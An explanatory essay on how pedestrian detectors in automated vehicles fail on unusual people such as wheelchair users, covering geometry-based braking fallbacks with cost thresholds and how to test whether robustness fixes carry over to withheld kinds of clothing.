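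A researcher tested a model for automated vehicles on footage of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards. According to *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, a brief from the American Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, the model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should drive into her. *Disability as an AI Outlier*, a short note on the learning website 1cademy, reports that later models, trained to recognise people in wheelchairs, indicated the same with "greater confidence", because they treated wheelchairs as always moving forwards.

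This is, as DREDF says, "anecdotal evidence". Neither retelling names the researcher. The friend is a woman in DREDF's version, while Treviranus's article describes a man called Adam. The story also lacks model names, the number of trials and any confidence scores.

However, more data of the usual kind could plausibly make a model more certain about an unusual case without making it more correct. Suppose a model has seen wheelchairs move only forwards, and it estimates the chance that one will move backwards using a standard rule for unseen events, $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ examples. The estimate is about 8% after 10 examples and 0.1% after 1,000. The same could happen if developers added thousands of images of road workers, all standing beside traffic cones.

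In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, Treviranus objects that systems for certifying ethical AI dismiss harms to unusual people as "merely anecdotal". Her objection is reasonable, because too few people move like her friend to ever produce impressive statistics. But anyone with a detector and some footage could repeat the test before and after adding wheelchair images to the training data, and publish the scores.

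### Braking for whatever is there

Another way to protect people in clothes missing from the training data is to use fallbacks that don't need the right label, such as Waymo's practice of slowing down in unusual scenes. A car's software can check whether anything solid is in the car's path or moving towards it, without having to identify it as a person. Lidar or a pair of cameras can measure the distances. The software can then predict an object's path from its measured positions, so its prediction for a wheelchair moving backwards doesn't depend on how wheelchairs usually move.

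The cost is needless braking for plastic bags, steam or overhanging twigs. If a needless stop does harm $c$ and hitting a person does harm $h$, braking is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the object is a person satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}.$$

If hitting someone is 10,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the probability that an object is a person is above about 1 in 10,000. If every object it braked for were right at that threshold, it would stop for nearly 10,000 bags and twigs for each person. Drivers would probably switch the system off long before it had made that many needless stops.

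Slowing down gently is justified at a lower probability than an emergency stop. If it does a hundredth of the harm of an emergency stop and prevents half the harm to a person, it is worthwhile at a probability of about 1 in 500,000. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second of processing needs 14.4 m to stop from 40 km/h but only 6.9 m from 25 km/h. Driving 50 m at the lower speed takes only 2.7 seconds longer, but drivers of ordinary cars might not accept frequent slowing.

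This fallback carries over to unseen clothes better than any training method, because it doesn't depend on how the clothes look to a classifier. However, it depends on the sensors, because braking for every radar echo would cause too many needless stops. A car without lidar or a second camera would need another reliable way to measure distance before it could use the fallback.

### Withholding whole kinds of clothing

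Most published gains don't show that a repair carries over to appearances the developers hadn't thought of. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods for this problem use images with group labels to choose their settings, even those that train without such labels. In the comparisons in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), the researchers picked the best version of every model by its worst-group accuracy. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it means the researchers used the "unusual" group to select the models. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, adds that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids the known shortcut, and that removing one shortcut can lead a model to rely on unknown ones.

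A proper test would keep whole kinds of clothing, not just single items, out of both training and tuning, because a detector trained on yellow safety vests will probably also detect people in orange ones. Developers might sort unusual clothes into six kinds, such as reflective work clothes, patterned fabrics, long coats, costumes, large hats and bulky loads. They would then repair the detector with images of five kinds, choose the threshold and all other settings without using the sixth, and count how many people in the sixth kind the detector misses before and after the repair.

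A test would also need a control detector trained on the same number of extra images of ordinary clothes, in case more data of any kind helps. The results should include false alarms and missed people in plain clothes, since a detector that puts boxes everywhere would seem to handle every outfit.

Such a test needs many different people, not just many frames. To have an 80% chance of confirming that the miss rate fell from 20% to 15%, developers would need to test the detector on about 900 people before the repair and another 900 after it, or fewer if both versions process the same images. Repeating the test six times, with a different kind withheld each time, would show where repairs carry over. If images of patterned fabrics helped with costumes but not with reflective strips, developers would know that they also need training images of reflective strips.
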